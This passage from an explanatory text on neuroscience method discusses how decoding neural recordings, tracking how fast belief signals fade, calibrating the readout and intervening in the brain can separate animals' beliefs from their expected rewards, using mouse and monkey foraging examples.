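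The researchers therefore looked for a distinctive sign of the action kernel. A mouse that treats its own choices as evidence will be misled by its mistakes, so it should do worse on invisible patches after an error than after a correct choice. A Bayes-optimal mouse would learn from the feedback which side had been right, so it would show no such difference. The researchers trained a decoder to find the Bayes-optimal prior in brain activity, then simulated a mouse that always chose the side the decoded prior favored. The simulated mouse did worse after errors. The Bayes-optimal prior has no such asymmetry, so the asymmetry must have come from the brain activity.

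After an error, the mouse also got a burst of noise and a delay, which could have disturbed its neural activity for a while and made the decoding worse. Other results are harder to explain this way. The decoded prior depended on at least the last five choices. In sessions where a mouse's behavior depended on choices further back, its neural activity did too. This relation disappeared when the researchers replaced past choices with past patches.

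The recordings therefore helped to choose between two accounts of what the mice expected. The accounts also predicted different behavior, so the recordings confirmed a choice that the behavior had already favored. Choosing between accounts that predict the same behavior is harder.

The design also doesn't separate belief from reward. When the patch is invisible and the block favors the right, choosing the right side earns water 80% of the time. The mouse's belief that the patch is on the right and the reward it expects from choosing that side, measured in drops, are therefore the same number. Findling and colleagues say the signal could be called "motor preparation" in motor areas or an "attentional signal" in sensory areas, and that its properties matter more than its name. But whether the signal reflects belief or expected reward matters for working out what a mouse believes and what it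 values.

They also argue that the expectation is not just a bias toward one action, because it strongly affected choices when the patch was invisible and hardly at all when it was clear. That rules out a habit of sometimes turning the wheel one way regardless of what the mouse sees, but not a preference for one side that the mouse weighs against the evidence. Adding 1 to the log-odds of choosing the right side raises the probability from 50% to 73% when the patch is invisible, but only from 98% to 99% when the patch is clear enough to give log-odds of 4. A mouse would behave this way whether it liked the right side more or expected the patch there more often.

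### Rival beliefs that decode equally well

Decoding accuracy can seldom distinguish similar beliefs. Suppose the light is off and the monkey has just eaten. Over the next ten steps, the belief based on the true rates has a correlation of 0.99 with the belief based on rates of 0.20 and 0.10. If the neural activity reflects the mistaken belief, and a single noisy readout accounts for 30% of the variation in that belief, the same readout will account for about 29% of the variation in the correct one.

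Linear decoding can't distinguish the hopeful monkey from the greedy one in the earlier example. The greedy monkey's belief in a good meal is always half the hopeful monkey's, and a linear decoder can fit any scale, so it will decode either belief equally well from any recording.

Neural activity can also support an account based only on rewards. *NeuRL* (2022) inferred a reward function from the behavior of rats and linked neural activity to the inferred immediate rewards. The model's response to simulated inhibition resembled the real response, and the paper describes this way of interpreting neural signals as very promising. But finding neural activity that matches an inferred reward or belief doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the same tendency to act can often be modeled as either.

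Recoding is more informative because it concerns how a signal changes as well as what it resembles. Behavior barely distinguished a monkey that assumes an appearance rate of 0.15 and has a press cost of 0.30 from one that assumes a rate of 0.20 and has a cost of 0.35. If both assume that food vanishes with probability 0.05, any deviation in the first monkey's belief shrinks to 80% of its size at each step, while a deviation in the second monkey's belief shrinks to 75%. Rescaling the readout doesn't change these percentages, so the experimenter can estimate them without knowing which firing rate corresponds to which belief.

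Noise in the readout makes deviations seem to fade faster. If noise accounts for a sixteenth of the readout's variance, the first monkey's deviations will appear to shrink to 75% after one step instead of 80%, the same as the second monkey's measured without noise. Looking two steps ahead helps separate them, because the noise lowers the estimate only once while the fading happens twice. The first monkey's deviations would then appear to shrink to 60% and the second's to 56%. This works only if the noise is independent from step to step, unlike the drift that Findling and colleagues had to correct for.

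Recoding still doesn't separate the hopeful monkey from the greedy one, because their beliefs fade at the same rate. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a scale for the neural readout, which the transparent boxes provide if the monkey can see that the food in the full one is good. Suppose a readout averages 10 spikes per second at the empty box and 30 at the full one. Then an average of 20 at the hidden box means the monkey is 50% sure of a good meal, and 15 means it is 25% sure. This works even if the neurons track expected reward, because the greedy monkey expects 0.5 from the hidden box and 2 from the full one, and 0.5 is 25% of 2.

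The calculation assumes that firing rates change in proportion to the belief. Pitkow and Angelaki favor a theory in which each spike adds to the log-probability of some interpretation of the scene. Suppose the experimenter calibrates the readout at boxes where the monkey is 5% and 95% sure of food, and the readout for the hidden box is a quarter of the way from the lower value to the higher one. The belief is 28% if the readout is linear in probability but 19% if it is linear in log-odds. Findling and colleagues decoded both forms and got broadly the same result, with 73 regions passing their test for probability and 92 for log-odds, so decoding accuracy alone may not show which scale to use.

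Pitkow and Angelaki describe another theory, in which neural activity at any instant represents one interpretation and the brain expresses uncertainty by switching between interpretations over time. A monkey that is 70% sure of food would then alternate between "full" and "empty" patterns, spending 70% of the time in the "full" one. Averaged over a second, this could look the same as a steady signal of 70%. An experimenter who tested the recoding step at short intervals would wrongly conclude that the monkey's belief keeps changing.

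An experimenter could also try to infer the animal's objective from its neurons without using its behavior. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* treats a network as if it maximized a reward minus λ times a coding cost. Doubling both terms leaves the best network unchanged, so the experimenter can infer only their relative size from neural activity. Separating rewards from costs is therefore a problem for neural data as well as for behavior.

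### Changing the reward while the belief stays the same

A better strategy is to find conditions in which belief, expected reward and action do not all change together. For example, the hopeful monkey gets a single chance to press the button. It starts 50% sure of food, with a press cost of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.2. The experimenter then either halves the portion, stiffens the button so that a press costs 0.55, or doubles the portion and shows a bluer light that lowers the belief to 25%.

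| Condition | Belief that food is there | Expected reward before the cost | Presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.50 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Half portion | 0.50 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Stiffer button | 0.50 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Bluer light, double portion | 0.25 | 0.50 | 73% |

Neurons that track the belief should change their activity only in the last condition, neurons that track expected reward only in the second, and neurons that prepare the press in both the second and third. The monkey must know the new portion and cost before it chooses, and the experimenter should compare activity before the press, when the monkey hasn't yet seen what is in the box.

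Single neurons may not fall neatly into these groups. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of rats as they learned how the food in a foraging task ran out and came back. Individual neurons reflected a mixture of the task's structure and the value of the options. As the rats learned the rule, the population's activity changed in a way that altered how the network learned values from rewards. An experimenter would therefore have to look for separate patterns across a population, and should expect them to change while the animal is still learning.

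Recordings can also help rule out a rival explanation. In the card game of Weiss and colleagues, people's choices were already evidence against the idea that those in control discounted cards that contradicted their beliefs. The recordings were further evidence against it, because the researchers could decode the strength of such cards from the brain's magnetic fields equally well whether or not people were in control.

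Interfering with the brain provides stronger evidence than recording from it. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* manipulated dopamine with optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons. The animals worked out which option was currently better from where rewards appeared. The manipulations indicated that dopamine did not drive the changes in the animals' beliefs. A recording alone might have suggested that it did, because dopamine activity responded prominently to unexpected rewards. The researchers propose that the cortex learns about hidden states by predicting what the animal will observe, while deeper structures called the basal ganglia learn values and actions.

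A similar intervention could test whether a neural pattern found in a foraging monkey serves as the monkey's belief. In the softmax model, raising the belief by 0.1 increases the log-odds of pressing by 0.1 × *r*/τ, so halving the portion should halve the effect. Lowering the press cost by 0.1 increases the log-odds by 0.1/τ regardless of the portion.

| | Presses, usual portion | Presses, half portion |
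|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 73% | 44% |
| Intervention raises the belief by 0.1 | 82% | 50% |
| Intervention lowers the press cost by 0.1 | 82% | 56% |

The two interventions have identical effects with the usual portion. With the half portion, the experimenter would need to record about 400 choices before those choices were typically 20 times more probable under the correct explanation than under the other.
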